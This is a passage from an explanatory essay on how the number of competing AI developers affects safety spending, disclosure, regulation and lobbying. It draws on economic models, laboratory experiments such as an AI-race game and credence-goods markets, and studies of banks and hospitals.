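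The provider, however, spends more on safety as the number of agencies grows, because its safety work helps every agency at once. With enough agencies, the provider does so much that the agencies stop adding safety work of their own, and total safety rises with each further agency. Having more firms buy from a developer can therefore have the opposite effect to having more firms compete downstream, even though in this model they are the same firms.

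The provider may still spend too little on safety, even judged only by the industry's profit, because it pays the whole cost of its safety work but recovers only part of the benefit through fees. Suppose it charges a flat subscription, captures half of the gain in each negotiation, and must collect four times as much data to make the data twice as useful. If the agencies still do some safety work of their own, the provider will collect about a quarter of the data that would maximise industry profit. The agencies would gain if they all paid it to do more, but each negotiates separately and has too little reason to pay for a benefit its rivals would share.

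AI developers are the providers in this model, and Tsoy only sketches the effect of adding a second one. A second provider gives each agency a better alternative, which lowers fees, but it does not change the value of a little more safety, so safety levels stay the same. If that is right, competition among developers only lowers prices for their customers. However, the sketch seems to hold the number of customers per provider fixed. In the main model, a provider with fewer customers spends less on safety, so dividing the same agencies among five providers could reduce safety. An agency that switches to an open-weight model will also generally end up with less total safety, because it loses the provider's contribution.

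Regulation works fairly well in the model. Requiring a minimum safety level never reduces total safety spending as long as the provider stays in business, though a very strict minimum may drive it out of the market. Moving existing liability from the agencies to the provider changes nothing, because the provider raises its fees to match. Tsoy contrasts these results with an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, in which weak safety rules can backfire.

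All of this concerns everyday failures such as toxic replies and bad advice. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk, and in the main model accidents affect spending only if they cost the agencies money. The result therefore supports the claim that competition disciplines firms for harm that also hurts them, but it doesn't address harm that falls only on others.

### Activists and the visible firm

Activists try to make the company bear some of that other harm. They use boycotts, bad publicity and appeals to staff to change a company's conduct without waiting for a law. Political economists call this private politics. Activists rarely have the money to campaign against every firm in an industry, so they have to choose which ones to target.

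Suppose a campaign persuades 2% of a company's subscribers to leave, each subscriber brings in $50 of profit a year, and meeting the activists' demand would cost $10 million. A company with 50 million subscribers would lose $50 million in a year and has good reason to give in, while a company with one million would lose $1 million and will probably refuse, even if its conduct is much worse. Activists who can run only one campaign do better to target the larger company, whose familiar name also makes it easier to interest the press. Campaigns therefore often target the most visible firm in an industry rather than the most harmful one. A developer that sells only to other businesses, or gives its models away, has few subscribers to lose.

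Rivals make a boycott more threatening because subscribers can join it without giving up AI. If the large company had no good substitute, perhaps only 0.2% of its subscribers would leave, and it could ignore the resulting loss of $5 million. One good substitute is enough to make a boycott more threatening, and adding a dozen poor ones would make little difference.

The outcome is less certain once the company gives in. It now bears a cost that its rivals do not, and some of the subscribers who left may have gone to a developer with lower standards. Rivals that expect to be the next target may adopt the same measure, which would raise standards across the industry. But if they expect the activists to run out of money or interest, they will keep their advantage by not adopting it.

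### Disclosure without an order

Customers and activists can react only to what they know, and developers hold most of the relevant information. Firms may reveal it even if no regulator orders them to, according to an argument economists call unravelling.

Suppose three developers have run the same safety test and scored 90, 60 and 30. Customers know the three scores but not which developer got which. If nobody publishes, customers expect 60 from each, the average of the three. The developer that scored 90 looks worse than it is, so it publishes its score. Customers now expect 45 from the two silent developers, the average of 60 and 30, so the developer that scored 60 publishes as well. Customers can then work out that the last developer scored 30, so it gains nothing by staying silent.

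The argument also works with a single developer. If customers know that it is equally likely to have scored 90, 60 or 30, they can reason about its silence in the same way. Developers disclose because customers are suspicious of silence, and competition only helps to arouse that suspicion. When two developers publish a score, people notice that the third has not. Some outside organisations now score developers on transparency, partly to make such gaps visible.

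Close rivals can also make disclosure more harmful to a developer, because a detailed test report may help a rival copy a safeguard or find out what a model can do. Suppose publishing hurts a developer as much as losing 20 points of reputation. The developer with 90 still publishes, because customers would otherwise credit it with only 60. The developer with 60 would gain only 15 points by publishing, so it doesn't, and customers can no longer tell it from the developer with 30. If rivals could use the report well enough to raise the harm to 35 points, nobody would publish. A developer that is far ahead may lose little by describing its tests, whereas one with a rival seven weeks behind could lose much of its lead.

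Customers also need to be able to check and compare developers' claims. If the developer with 30 can claim 90 undetected, customers will ignore all such claims, even true ones. A true figure may also be of little use if customers can't compare it with others, as with the measure that OpenAI published in November 2026, which each developer computes on its own data. And if customers don't know whether a developer ran a test, its silence may mean only that there is no result. A developer that fears a bad score then has a reason not to run the test, which is worse for safety conduct than running it and hiding the result.

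Unravelling also depends on an audience that cares about the score. Customers will reward a developer whose model makes few errors in their own work, but they may not reward one whose model rarely helps with fraud against other people. If they don't, publishing the fraud score gains the developer no sales, and any pressure to publish it would have to come from regulators, investors or its own staff.

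### Regulators who can compare firms

Regulators also know less than the firms they regulate, but they can learn something by comparing firms. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, starts from a regulated monopoly with little incentive to cut its costs. If a regulator lets a water company charge whatever its water costs to supply, the company gains nothing by supplying it more cheaply. Shleifer proposes basing each firm's price on the costs of identical firms elsewhere.

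Suppose three water companies, each with its own region, spend $100, $90 and $80 per household. The regulator lets each one charge the average cost of the other two, so they may charge $85, $90 and $95. The first company loses $15 per household, the second breaks even and the third makes $15. If the first company cuts its costs to $80, it can still charge $85, so it makes $5 per household. Households in the other two regions then pay less, because their prices fall to $80 and $85.

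In Shleifer's model, every firm reduces its costs by the amount that is best for society. The regulator can adjust the comparison for observable differences between firms, such as pipe length. Shleifer compares the scheme with the way Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people, paid hospitals according to the patient's diagnosis. The guide *Yardstick Regulation*, by the Body of Knowledge on Infrastructure Regulation, adds that the method reduces firms' information advantage over regulators.

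A regulator could judge claims about AI safety in a similar way. If a developer objected that a test would delay its release by six months, but two rivals had run the same test in six weeks, the regulator would have a reason to doubt the claim. If there were only one developer, its claim would be hard to contradict. Adding a second developer matters most because it makes comparison possible. A third helps the regulator see which of two conflicting claims is the outlier.

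Yardstick comparison is less suited to safety than to costs, though. A water company profits from any cost it saves, which moves the yardstick in the direction the regulator wants, but AI developers save money by testing less, which moves it the other way. If three developers all test for two weeks, two weeks looks normal, and a developer that tested for ten would look slow. The regulator can see from the comparison that one developer does less than the others, but it needs an independent idea of what is enough to tell whether all of them do too little.

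Firms may also collude to distort the comparison. Chong and Huet (2006), in *Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives*, model two identical firms that repeatedly face this kind of regulation, and find that collusion is harder to sustain if the regulator rewards a firm for telling the truth. Sobel (1999), in *A Reexamination of Yardstick Competition*, argues that yardstick comparison may discourage investments needed for efficient operation, and that a regulator may do better with less information. A firm has little reason to invest if it expects the regulator to discover and take all of its gains. Similarly, an AI developer could be discouraged from finding a cheaper way to test its models if it expected the regulator to respond by demanding more tests.

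A government's threat to stop buying from a developer is also more believable when there are several suppliers. Suppose a ministry values the leading developer's model at 100 and threatens to stop buying it unless the developer accepts outside testing. If the next-best model is worth 90 to the ministry, the ministry loses 10 by carrying out the threat. If there is no other supplier, it loses 100, and the developer will probably not believe the threat. A regulator considering whether to suspend a model has a similar problem when hospitals and banks depend on that model.

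This leverage depends much more on the quality of the next-best model than on the number of suppliers. Nine rivals whose models were worth 20 to the ministry would give it less leverage than one whose model was worth 90. When two developers are almost level at the top, as in November 2026, a government would lose fairly little by switching, if the second developer would accept the terms that the first refused. But a government can use its leverage for any demand, including a demand for fewer safeguards. A developer that agreed to fewer safeguards would be more responsive to its customer, but its safety conduct might get worse.

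### Lobbying and the number of firms

Firms that dislike a rule can try to change it. Foarta, Callander and Sugaya (2021) write in *Market Competition and Political Influence* that in 1971 the economist George Stigler described an industry cartel that made demands of policymakers and kept all the benefits of political protection. They add that a later economist, Fred McChesney, reversed the relationship, arguing that policymakers who can make demands of firms may take all the benefit for themselves. In either case, a regulator may be highly responsive to industry and much less so to the public.

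Lobbying has its own collective action problem, which economists associate with Mancur Olson. Suppose a new rule would cost an industry $100 million and a campaign to defeat it would cost $20 million. A monopoly would pay for the campaign. With ten equal firms, each would lose only $10 million from the rule, so none would pay for the campaign alone, and each would like the other nine to pay for it. With two equal firms, each would lose $50 million and would pay for the campaign alone if it had to. An industry with few firms is therefore easier to organise than one with many.

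Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024), in *Political Power and Market Power*, add a reason why competition can reduce lobbying that does not depend on free-riding. Firms that win a favour from the government still have to compete with one another. Suppose a new tariff keeps out foreign goods and raises demand for domestic ones. Competing firms respond by selling more, which pushes the price down and gives part of the gain to customers. A firm without competitors keeps more of the gain, so it has more reason to lobby for the tariff.

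In the model, the industry's total profit is *c*(*A* − 1 + *R*)², where *A* is the size of the market and *R* is the amount of favourable regulation. The value of *c* depends on the number of firms, and is 1/4 for one firm, 2/9 for two and 5/36 for five. The policymaker is reluctant to depart from the best policy, so firms have to pay *wR*²/2 in compensation, where *w* measures that reluctance. The policymaker chooses the *R* that maximises the industry's profit minus this cost, which is *R* = 2*c*(*A* − 1)/(*w* − 2*c*). The table uses *A* = 2 and *w* = 2.

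| Firms in the industry | Favourable regulation | Total lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.082 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.026 |

The units are arbitrary, but a merger from two firms to one raises lobbying by 36%, and five firms lobby for much less than two do. This happens even though firms in the model can coordinate perfectly. Olson's problem would further lower the figures for two and five firms.

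Cowgill and colleagues then tested the prediction on American companies from 1999 to 2017. They grouped together companies that would eventually merge and followed each group as a single unit, adding up its members' lobbying both before and after the merger. Simply comparing merged companies with others would have been misleading, because merged companies are larger and large companies lobby more. Most of the roughly 12,000 units were single companies that never merged in the data. The researchers also controlled for total revenue.

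Companies do not merge at random, so the study uses two methods. The first compares each group's lobbying spending before and after a merger. The second uses the fact that mergers come in waves. It predicts how many mergers a group will have from the waves in the industries where it originally earned its revenue, then relates lobbying to that predicted number. The second method should be less sensitive to whatever led a particular company to merge when it did.

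| Average effect of one merger | Before-and-after comparison | Merger waves |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying per half-year | $69,000–$74,000 more | $142,000–$179,000 more |
| Campaign contributions per half-year | about $4,000 more | $9,000–$11,000 more |
| Chance of having started in-house lobbying | 1.5 percentage points higher | about 7 percentage points higher |
| Lobbying by the industry's trade associations per half-year | $154,000–$209,000 more | not estimated |

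Cowgill and colleagues estimate that merging firms increase their lobbying by about 15% to 35%. The evidence of an effect on campaign contributions is weaker, and the result is not statistically significant in one version of the first method. The effect on lobbying was larger for big companies and for mergers within one industry, as the theory predicts. This effect also tends to last. Once a company had its own lobbying office, it lobbied in 87% of the remaining half-years.

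The study also tested other explanations. Companies might lobby to get a merger approved, but lobbying spending rose little in the six months before one. Merged companies might also attract more hostile attention and lobby to defend themselves, but a measure of how much of each company's calls with investors dealt with political risk showed no general increase after mergers.

The study is good evidence that mergers lead to more spending on lobbying, but weaker evidence that concentrated industries get the rules they want. Cowgill and colleagues did not examine which policies the lobbyists supported or whether they succeeded, and they acknowledge that industry-backed rules, perhaps including some safety standards, can benefit consumers. They also cite McCarty and Shahshahani, who found no strong relationship across industries between economic concentration and the concentration of lobbying.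 Equitable Growth's *New research suggests connections between market concentration and the exercise of political power*, a commentary on an earlier version, points out that much lobbying goes unreported and that a powerful merged company may have other ways to exert influence.

### When market power and political power feed each other

The model by Foarta and colleagues shows how a market lead can turn into political protection, and why this eventually stops. Two firms compete year after year. The leader has better technology and can pay to improve it. A self-interested policymaker can shut out the follower by setting a minimum technology standard that only the leader meets. In return, the leader pays the policymaker a fixed share of the extra profit it earns as a monopolist. If the policymaker does not intervene, the follower stays in the market and catches up by one step for free.

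At first the two kinds of power reinforce each other. A firm that gets slightly ahead receives protection, which stops its rival from catching up, and it uses the time to get further ahead. In an interview with Simmons (2023) for Stanford's business school, Sugaya gave the real example of the American telephone company AT&T, whose regulation in 1913 effectively created a monopoly that lasted 70 years.

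Suppose, with made-up figures, that the leader would earn 100 as a monopolist and 60 with a competitor. Protection from competition is worth 40 to the leader, and a policymaker who takes half receives 20. Once the leader is far ahead, it might earn 120 as a monopolist and 104 with a competitor that is hardly a threat. Protection is now worth 16, and the policymaker receives only 8. Suppose that letting the follower catch up one step would raise next year's payment to 10. If the policymaker values next year's money at 90% of this year's, that payment is worth 9 today, which is more than 8. The policymaker therefore removes the protection so that the leader will need it again.

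A leader that expects this stops improving its technology just before the point at which it would lose protection. The market then remains with one protected firm, and the level of technology is never higher than under permanent protection and usually lower. The policymaker's strategy, which Foarta and colleagues call managed competition, can leave the public without either the low prices of a competitive market or the innovation that even a permanently protected monopolist would have funded.

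More competition can therefore make matters worse. In one variant of the model, the follower leaves for good if the policymaker shuts it out for long enough. Its exit weakens the competitive threat but also the policymaker's power over the leader, and the leader invests more than it would as an ordinary monopolist or with a competitor. Foarta and colleagues conclude that economists cannot assume that competition makes markets efficient if a self-interested policymaker decides how much competition there is.

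The model includes technology and efficiency but has no variable for safety. It still gives a reason to look closely when a leading developer welcomes regulation. A safety standard so demanding that only the leader could meet it would have the same effect on its rivals as the technology standard in the model. The leader would comply very well, and the standard might even be justified, but the leader's willingness to comply would be poor evidence that it was responding to the public. The model also depends on a policymaker who profits from protection, which fits some governments much better than others.

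### When many firms lobby together

An industry with many firms can still lobby effectively. In the example with ten firms and a rule that would cost them $100 million in total, a trade association could collect $2 million from each firm to pay for the $20 million campaign. If the campaign succeeded, each firm would save $10 million and be $8 million better off. This solves Olson's problem, provided the association can stop members from leaving the bill to others. Cowgill and colleagues cite Bombardini and Trebbi, who found that firms in more competitive sectors are more likely to lobby through trade associations, while firms in concentrated sectors more often lobby alone.

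Joint lobbying also reduces what a regulator gains from comparing several firms. If ten developers each estimate the cost of a safety test, the regulator gets ten figures, and the lowest might make the others look inflated. If they leave the estimate to their trade association, the regulator gets only one figure, which will probably be high.

However, competing firms will not always resist regulation. The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggests that close rivals may welcome a rule that binds them all, and they may be able to pass part of its cost on to customers. They have much less reason to accept the rule if they also compete with foreign or open-weight developers that it does not cover.

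Some rules divide an industry. A leader may want a standard that its challenger cannot afford, and the challenger will then lobby against it. If the two merged, this kind of lobbying would shrink. In an earlier version of their paper, Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2022) therefore found that, in theory, greater concentration could either increase or reduce lobbying. In September 2026, Meta and Nvidia opposed the common standards that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google favoured. That split looks more like this case than like a united industry. Such a split can help a regulator because each side has a reason to point out what the other leaves out, though neither has much reason to mention harm to people outside the industry.

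## Experiments: how people behave when they compete

In race and market models, everyone acts only in their own interest. Real people may be kinder or more spiteful than that, or confused. Researchers can test how people behave by putting them in an artificial race or market, paying them according to their results, and changing one feature at a time. Between them, the experiments below measured caution, honesty, quality and restraint, but none measured responsiveness itself.

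### An AI race between two people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants online and asked each to play a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choice, position, earnings and accumulated risk. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

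Unsafe development also earned more points in each round. Two Safe players earned 1 point each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. But the winner, or either player in a tie, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, someone who chose Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20% chance of a setback.

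The temptation to choose Unsafe was strong. In a nine-round race, two players who both choose Safe throughout tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins and can expect about 99 points even with the 90% maximum, while the other gets 8.6. If both choose Unsafe throughout, they tie again, but each can expect only 7 points with the 90% maximum and 27 with the 60% maximum. The groups with those two maximums therefore faced the kind of collective action problem that Askell and colleagues describe. With the 10% maximum, two players who always choose Unsafe can expect 61 points each, slightly more than if they had always chosen Safe.

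Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions: that participants would be more careful with the 90% maximum than with the 60% one, and that a person's willingness to gamble, measured by a choice among six coin-flip bets, would predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time.

The researchers added the 10% group later, and its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time. This is weak evidence that a higher personal risk makes people more careful. The difference is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance in the main regressions, which control for earlier moves and personal characteristics. The groups also played at different times and had different mixes of participants, with people from South Africa making up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group.

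After these null results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 participants. The clearest was that people tended to follow a rival's Unsafe move with one of their own. In the two fullest regressions, the coefficients on the rival's last move are 0.64 and 0.61, so the odds of choosing Unsafe were almost twice as high after a rival had chosen it. Someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it about 65% of the time after a rival did.

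The copying effect is weaker in the type of regression the researchers preregistered, which allows some pairs to be more reckless overall than others. The coefficient there is 0.28, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Part of the apparent copying may therefore reflect these differences between pairs.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each extra step of lead was associated with odds of choosing Unsafe about a quarter lower in one full regression (p = 0.048). In the other full regression, which leaves out the player's first-round choice, the odds were about a fifth lower, and the result was not significant (p = 0.113). If the player had just chosen Unsafe, a larger lead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play. Simpler regressions that don't separate these cases also link being ahead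 with more Unsafe play, though not significantly.

One likely reason for the mixed results is that a player in this race could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the rival, not through talent or better chips. The leaders were therefore, on average, the more reckless players, which makes it hard to separate the effect of being ahead from the habits that put a player ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han describe their results as associations, not causal effects.

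In this race, a lead shrinks only when the follower chooses Unsafe and the leader chooses Safe, so the leader loses ground and sees its rival cut corners at the same time. For example, a leader might be one step ahead after a safe round and have a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe. The coefficients of the regression with the significant result imply that this chance would rise to about 70% once the rival chose Unsafe and halved the lead. Most of the increase comes from copying the rival, and less from the lost ground.

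If AI developers behaved the same way, a leader would be least willing to keep a costly safeguard just after a close rival had dropped one. The record of developers matching each other's pledges is better evidence on that point, though. A real lead can also shrink because a rival buys more chips or has a better idea. Neither could happen in the game, so the experiment does not show how a leader would react.

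The number of rivals did not vary either, because every race had two players. The experiment therefore does not measure how safety would change with a third developer, or how it differs between having one rival and having none.

Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which players tend to adopt whichever strategy earns more. At the lowest level of risk, the most successful strategy is to always choose Unsafe. At the middle level it is to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at the highest it is to start with Safe and then copy the rival. The simulation fits the participants' behaviour best when earnings have very little influence on which strategies spread, so it is better read as an illustration of how copying a rival could persist than as a test of whether it does.

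### Does competition make people behave worse?

In that race, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. But many public demands on AI developers concern harm to other people, so it also matters whether competition makes people less honest or less considerate. A well-known earlier experiment found that people were more willing to give up money to save a mouse's life when they decided alone than when they traded in a market. Later experiments with different designs had conflicting results.

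Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, studied how much the measured effect of competition on moral behaviour depends on an experiment's design. They invited research teams to submit an online experiment with one group that competed and one that did not. Ninety-five teams submitted designs. The organisers drew 50 of these teams at random, and 45 delivered working software. The organisers then ran all 45 experiments at once, randomly assigning 18,123 participants, about 400 to each design. Twenty-three designs measured cheating or deception, nine measured donations to charity, nine measured generosity to other participants, and four measured something else.

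Because the designs measured different things, the researchers expressed each effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals differ. They then averaged the effects, allowing for the true effect to vary between designs. On average, competition worsened moral behaviour by 0.086 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.144). This effect is small, meaning that a randomly chosen person who competed would behave worse than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if competition made no difference.

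Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect of competition varied across designs with a standard deviation of about 0.17, twice the size of the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten. Individually, seven of the 45 experiments gave at least suggestive evidence that competition made behaviour worse, two gave such evidence that it made behaviour better, and the other 36 gave no clear evidence either way.

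Poor designs do not seem to explain the spread in results. Each team rated ten of the other teams' designs before the data came in, and these ratings accounted for almost none of the variation. However, the higher-rated half of the designs showed no clear harmful effect of competition on average.

These results are hard to reconcile with a general claim that competition corrupts people or that it improves them. The details of the competition seem to matter more than its presence. The experiments also compared some competition with none, rather than close rivals with distant ones. *Psychological constraint on unethical behavior in team-based competition* (2023) cites an experiment on levels of competition, in which a medium level was the most likely to produce unethical behaviour, and adds that the reason is far from clear.

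Huber and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from any single experimental design. This applies to the two-player AI race, where a smaller prize or a setback that also hurt the loser might produce quite different results.

### Buyers who cannot judge what they need

Whether customers can tell good work from bad could matter a great deal. A driver whose car breaks down usually has to rely on the mechanic to say what is wrong, and may never learn whether the repair was the right one. Economists call such services credence goods. AI safety has some of the same features. Askell and colleagues argue that buyers cannot judge the safety of a complex model.

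Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, built such markets in the laboratory with 936 students. Each market had four sellers and four buyers and ran for 16 rounds. In every round, each buyer was equally likely to need a cheap treatment, which cost the seller 2 points, or an expensive one, which cost 6. Only the seller knew which one the buyer needed. A treatment was worth 10 points to the buyer if it solved the problem and nothing otherwise. A buyer or seller who did not trade received 1.6 points.

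In some markets, each buyer met one seller at random and could only accept or refuse. In others, buyers saw all four sellers' prices and chose among them, which is what the researchers mean by competition. They combined both kinds of market with different rules. Under liability, a seller had to provide a treatment that solved the problem. Under verifiability, a seller could provide the wrong treatment but had to charge for the one provided. The table shows the results when buyers could not recognise sellers from earlier rounds. "Undertreated" is the share of buyers who needed the expensive treatment but got the cheap one.

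| Rule | Sellers each buyer could choose from | Buyers who traded | Average price paid | Undertreated | Share of possible gains achieved | Buyer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 45% | 7.1 | 53% | 18% | 1.0 |
| None | 4 | 73% | 5.4 | 73% | 13% | 1.2 |
| Verifiability | 1 | 50% | 6.4 | 60% | 16% | 1.1 |
| Verifiability | 4 | 88% | 5.2 | 53% | 34% | 2.2 |
| Liability | 1 | 82% | 7.8 | Impossible | 84% | 2.1 |
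| Liability | 4 | 99% | 5.4 | Impossible | 92% | 4.6 |

Competition lowered prices and increased trade under every rule, but without a rule it did not improve treatment. The undertreatment rate was higher with competition, although the difference was not statistically significant, and buyers would still have earned more by staying out of the market. This is consistent with the prices, because buyers could compare prices but not honesty. Sellers therefore competed on price until the average was 5.4 points, less than the 6 points the expensive treatment cost to provide.

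Liability increased gains far more than competition did. When buyers had no choice of seller, liability raised the share of possible gains achieved from 18% to 84%. Adding competition then cut prices by almost a third and more than doubled buyers' earnings, but it left sellers earning less, on average, than if they had not traded at all.

Buyers reacted to bad treatment. In the markets without liability or a choice of seller, they traded 57% of the time after a treatment that worked and 32% after one that did not. But they could not tell which seller had cheated them, so when they stopped trading, honest sellers lost business too. Allowing buyers to recognise sellers made little difference in most markets. Without liability, buyers did best when they could recognise sellers, choose among them and check what they had received. Undertreatment was then 36%, and the market achieved 46% of the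 possible gains. Together, transparency, reputation and competition can do some good, but in this experiment they achieved only about half as much as liability did alone.

When there was no rule and buyers could not choose their seller, about a quarter of the students acting as sellers still provided the right treatment in all 16 rounds, even though cheating would have earned them more. They behaved well without being responsive to buyers, who could not ask for the right treatment or reward the sellers who provided it.

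The main caveat in applying this result to AI developers is that "liability" in the experiment was perfect, because Dulleck and colleagues removed the option of providing too little. Real liability works through courts, after the harm has happened, and only if somebody can prove who caused it. The result is therefore better evidence for an enforced minimum standard than for the partial liability in Choi and colleagues' model. Another caveat is that the harm fell on buyers, who discovered when a treatment had failed, and not on third parties.

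### Two sellers or four

If no rule forces developers to be careful, they might still hold back as long as their rivals do. The nearest evidence on how large a group of firms can keep this up comes from experiments on collusion among sellers. In a typical experiment, several sellers repeatedly decide how much to produce, and the price falls as their total production rises. Together they earn the most if everyone holds back, but each seller can earn more by raising production while the others hold back.

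A made-up market shows why the number of sellers matters. Suppose the price is 100 minus total production, and production costs nothing. Two sellers maximize their combined profit if they produce 25 each and earn 1,250 each. If one secretly raises its production to whatever level earns it the most, it makes 1,406, or 12.5% more. Four sellers maximize their combined profit if they produce 12.5 each and earn 625 each. One that cheats can then earn 977, or 56% more. With more sellers, each gives up a larger share of its possible profit by holding back, and has to trust more rivals to do the same.

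Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two are few and four are many*, found more collusion in markets with two sellers than in markets with four. Most later experiments had similar results. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reviews several, including one by Roux and Thöni that replicated the result and one by Fonseca and colleagues in which collusion increased as the number of sellers fell from six to four and from four to two. These findings come from markets where sellers could not communicate or punish one another directly.

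More time does not seem to help larger groups collude. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran markets for 1,200 rounds. Two-seller markets gradually became more collusive, but none of the four-seller markets became permanently collusive, and their average production stayed above the level at which each seller maximizes its profit given what the others produce.

This suggests that voluntary restraint on safety would be easier for two leading developers than for four or more. In late 2026, the frontier market has two or three companies near the top, which is close to the range in which restraint sometimes lasts without anyone enforcing it. But the restraint in these experiments came at the customers' expense. Two developers that can trust each other to spend longer on testing may also be able to trust each other not to cut prices, so having few rivals could make developers more careful about safety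 but less responsive to their customers.

Having few rivals is not enough to produce restraint, either. The players in the AI race had only one rival each and saw that rival's every move, yet they chose Unsafe more than half the time. One difference from the collusion experiments is the prize. In those experiments, a seller that held back while a rival cheated lost some profit in that round and could respond in the next. In the AI race, a single unanswered Unsafe move could decide who won 100 points. In the race models, too, the value of a small advantage is a source of danger, and it may well matter more here than whether there are two rivals or four.

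Restraint on safety is also harder to check. Sellers in laboratory experiments usually learn what the market produced, but an AI developer cannot easily see how long its rival tested a model. However, AI developers can talk to one another, as far as antitrust law permits.

### From participants to companies

The stakes in these experiments were small. Participants in the AI race could earn a bonus of at most £5, and the students in the credence-goods experiment took home about €14 on average. A company that loses its place at the frontier may lose billions, and one that causes a disaster may not survive. Larger stakes could make a developer more eager or more afraid to copy a reckless rival, and the experiments provide little evidence about which.

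Companies also make decisions differently from individuals. A board can overrule a chief executive who wants to match a rival's early release, while investors may press a cautious one to hurry. Safety staff can object, resign or go to the press. Any of these could weaken or strengthen the habit of copying. The choice of participants may matter too. The review of collusion experiments describes a study by Waichman and colleagues that found more collusion with two sellers than with three, but the difference was not significant among the managers who took part.

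The larger gap is that these experiments do not show how a company with rivals reacts when an outsider asks it to be more careful, because almost nobody in them could make a demand. The AI race had no customers, regulators or members of the public. Buyers in the credence-goods markets could leave but could not complain, and the experimenters set the liability rule, so sellers could not lobby against it or evade it. The experiments do give fairly good evidence that price competition does not fix poor quality that buyers cannot see, and some evidence that restraint is harder in larger groups.

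An experiment could come closer to that by giving players one, two or four rivals and making a third person bear part of the harm from Unsafe moves. That person could ask for Safe moves and, in only some groups, could also impose a fine. The change in players' choices after the request would directly measure responsiveness, at least among people playing for a few pounds.

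## Studies of other industries: safety, disclosure and compliance

Banks and hospitals deal with inspectors, journalists and customers who complain, all of whom the laboratory experiments left out. Governments have also changed how much competition banks and hospitals face, earlier or more sharply in some places than in others, so researchers can compare those that gained many rivals with those that gained few.

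More competition led American banks to publish more reliable accounts but also made them riskier. In English hospitals in the 1990s, it shortened waiting times but increased deaths among heart-attack patients. When the government later fixed the prices that hospitals received, competition seems to have reduced those deaths.

### Disclosure: banks with more rivals kept better accounts

For most of the twentieth century, American states kept out banks from other states. In the 1980s they began to admit them, some from any state and others only from states that did the same in return. California admitted banks from Arizona, Oregon, Texas and three other states in 1987, from Idaho in 1988, and from Nevada and New Mexico in 1989. A federal law removed the remaining barriers in 1995.

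Jiang, Levine and Lin (2016), in *Competition and Bank Opacity*, used these changes to measure the competition each bank faced. Banks tend to expand into places near their headquarters, so when California let in banks from Arizona, a bank in southern California faced a greater threat of competition than one in the north of the state. For each bank, they counted the states whose banks could now enter its market and gave nearer states more weight. They could then compare banks in the same state and quarter, which had the same state laws, examiners and local economy.

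Jiang and colleagues measured disclosure mainly through loan-loss provisions, the money a bank sets aside for loans it doesn't expect to be repaid. Managers have some freedom over the amount, and they can make profits look steadier than they are by setting aside too much in good years and too little in bad ones. The researchers predicted each bank's provisions from its bad loans, size, loan growth and local economy. They treated any gap between the predicted and actual figures, in either direction, as a sign that managers had adjusted the accounts.

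The data cover 911 bank holding companies (companies that own banks) from 1986 to 2006. A one-standard-deviation increase in competition reduced the unexplained gap by about 10%. In a simpler before-and-after comparison, the median gap was 28% of earnings before a state opened its borders and about 13% afterwards.

Jiang and colleagues also counted restatements, in which a bank corrects earnings it has already reported. Few restatements involve fraud, but each one means the bank's original figures did not follow accounting rules, so restatements are a rough measure of compliance as well as transparency. Listed banks were 14.5 percentage points less likely to restate their earnings in a given year, starting two years after their state let out-of-state banks open branches.

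The average before the change was only 15%, so this would mean restatements almost disappeared, which is hard to believe. States all allowed outside branches between 1994 and 1997, which leaves little difference in timing to learn from. The main statistical method also dropped many observations, although a simpler method gave a similar result. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size. A restatement happens only if someone notices the mistake, and if rivals make mistakes easier to notice, restatements should have become more common for a while, not less.

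Comparison with other banks is probably one reason for the improvement. Jiang and colleagues cite a survey of 169 chief financial officers, who named comparison with similar firms as one of the most important ways to detect manipulated earnings. Investors and regulators can compare banks more easily when the banks compete in the same markets and come to resemble one another. This is yardstick comparison, used to check the honesty of accounts instead of costs. Banks that compete on price also need to borrow cheaply, and investors charge more to companies whose accounts they distrust.

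Competition could also make disclosure worse. A firm may hide information to keep rivals from using it, and a manager who fears a takeover may manipulate the accounts to prevent one. Studies of companies outside banking have had mixed results. According to the review by Jiang and colleagues, two found that competition increased earnings manipulation, one found fewer restatements in industries that tariff cuts had exposed to foreign competition, and another found no significant connection.

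The evidence is divided even in banking. Bushman, Hendricks and Williams (2016), in *Bank Competition*, measured competition from the wording of banks' annual reports. They found that banks facing more competition were slower to recognise losses on their loans, which looks like worse disclosure.

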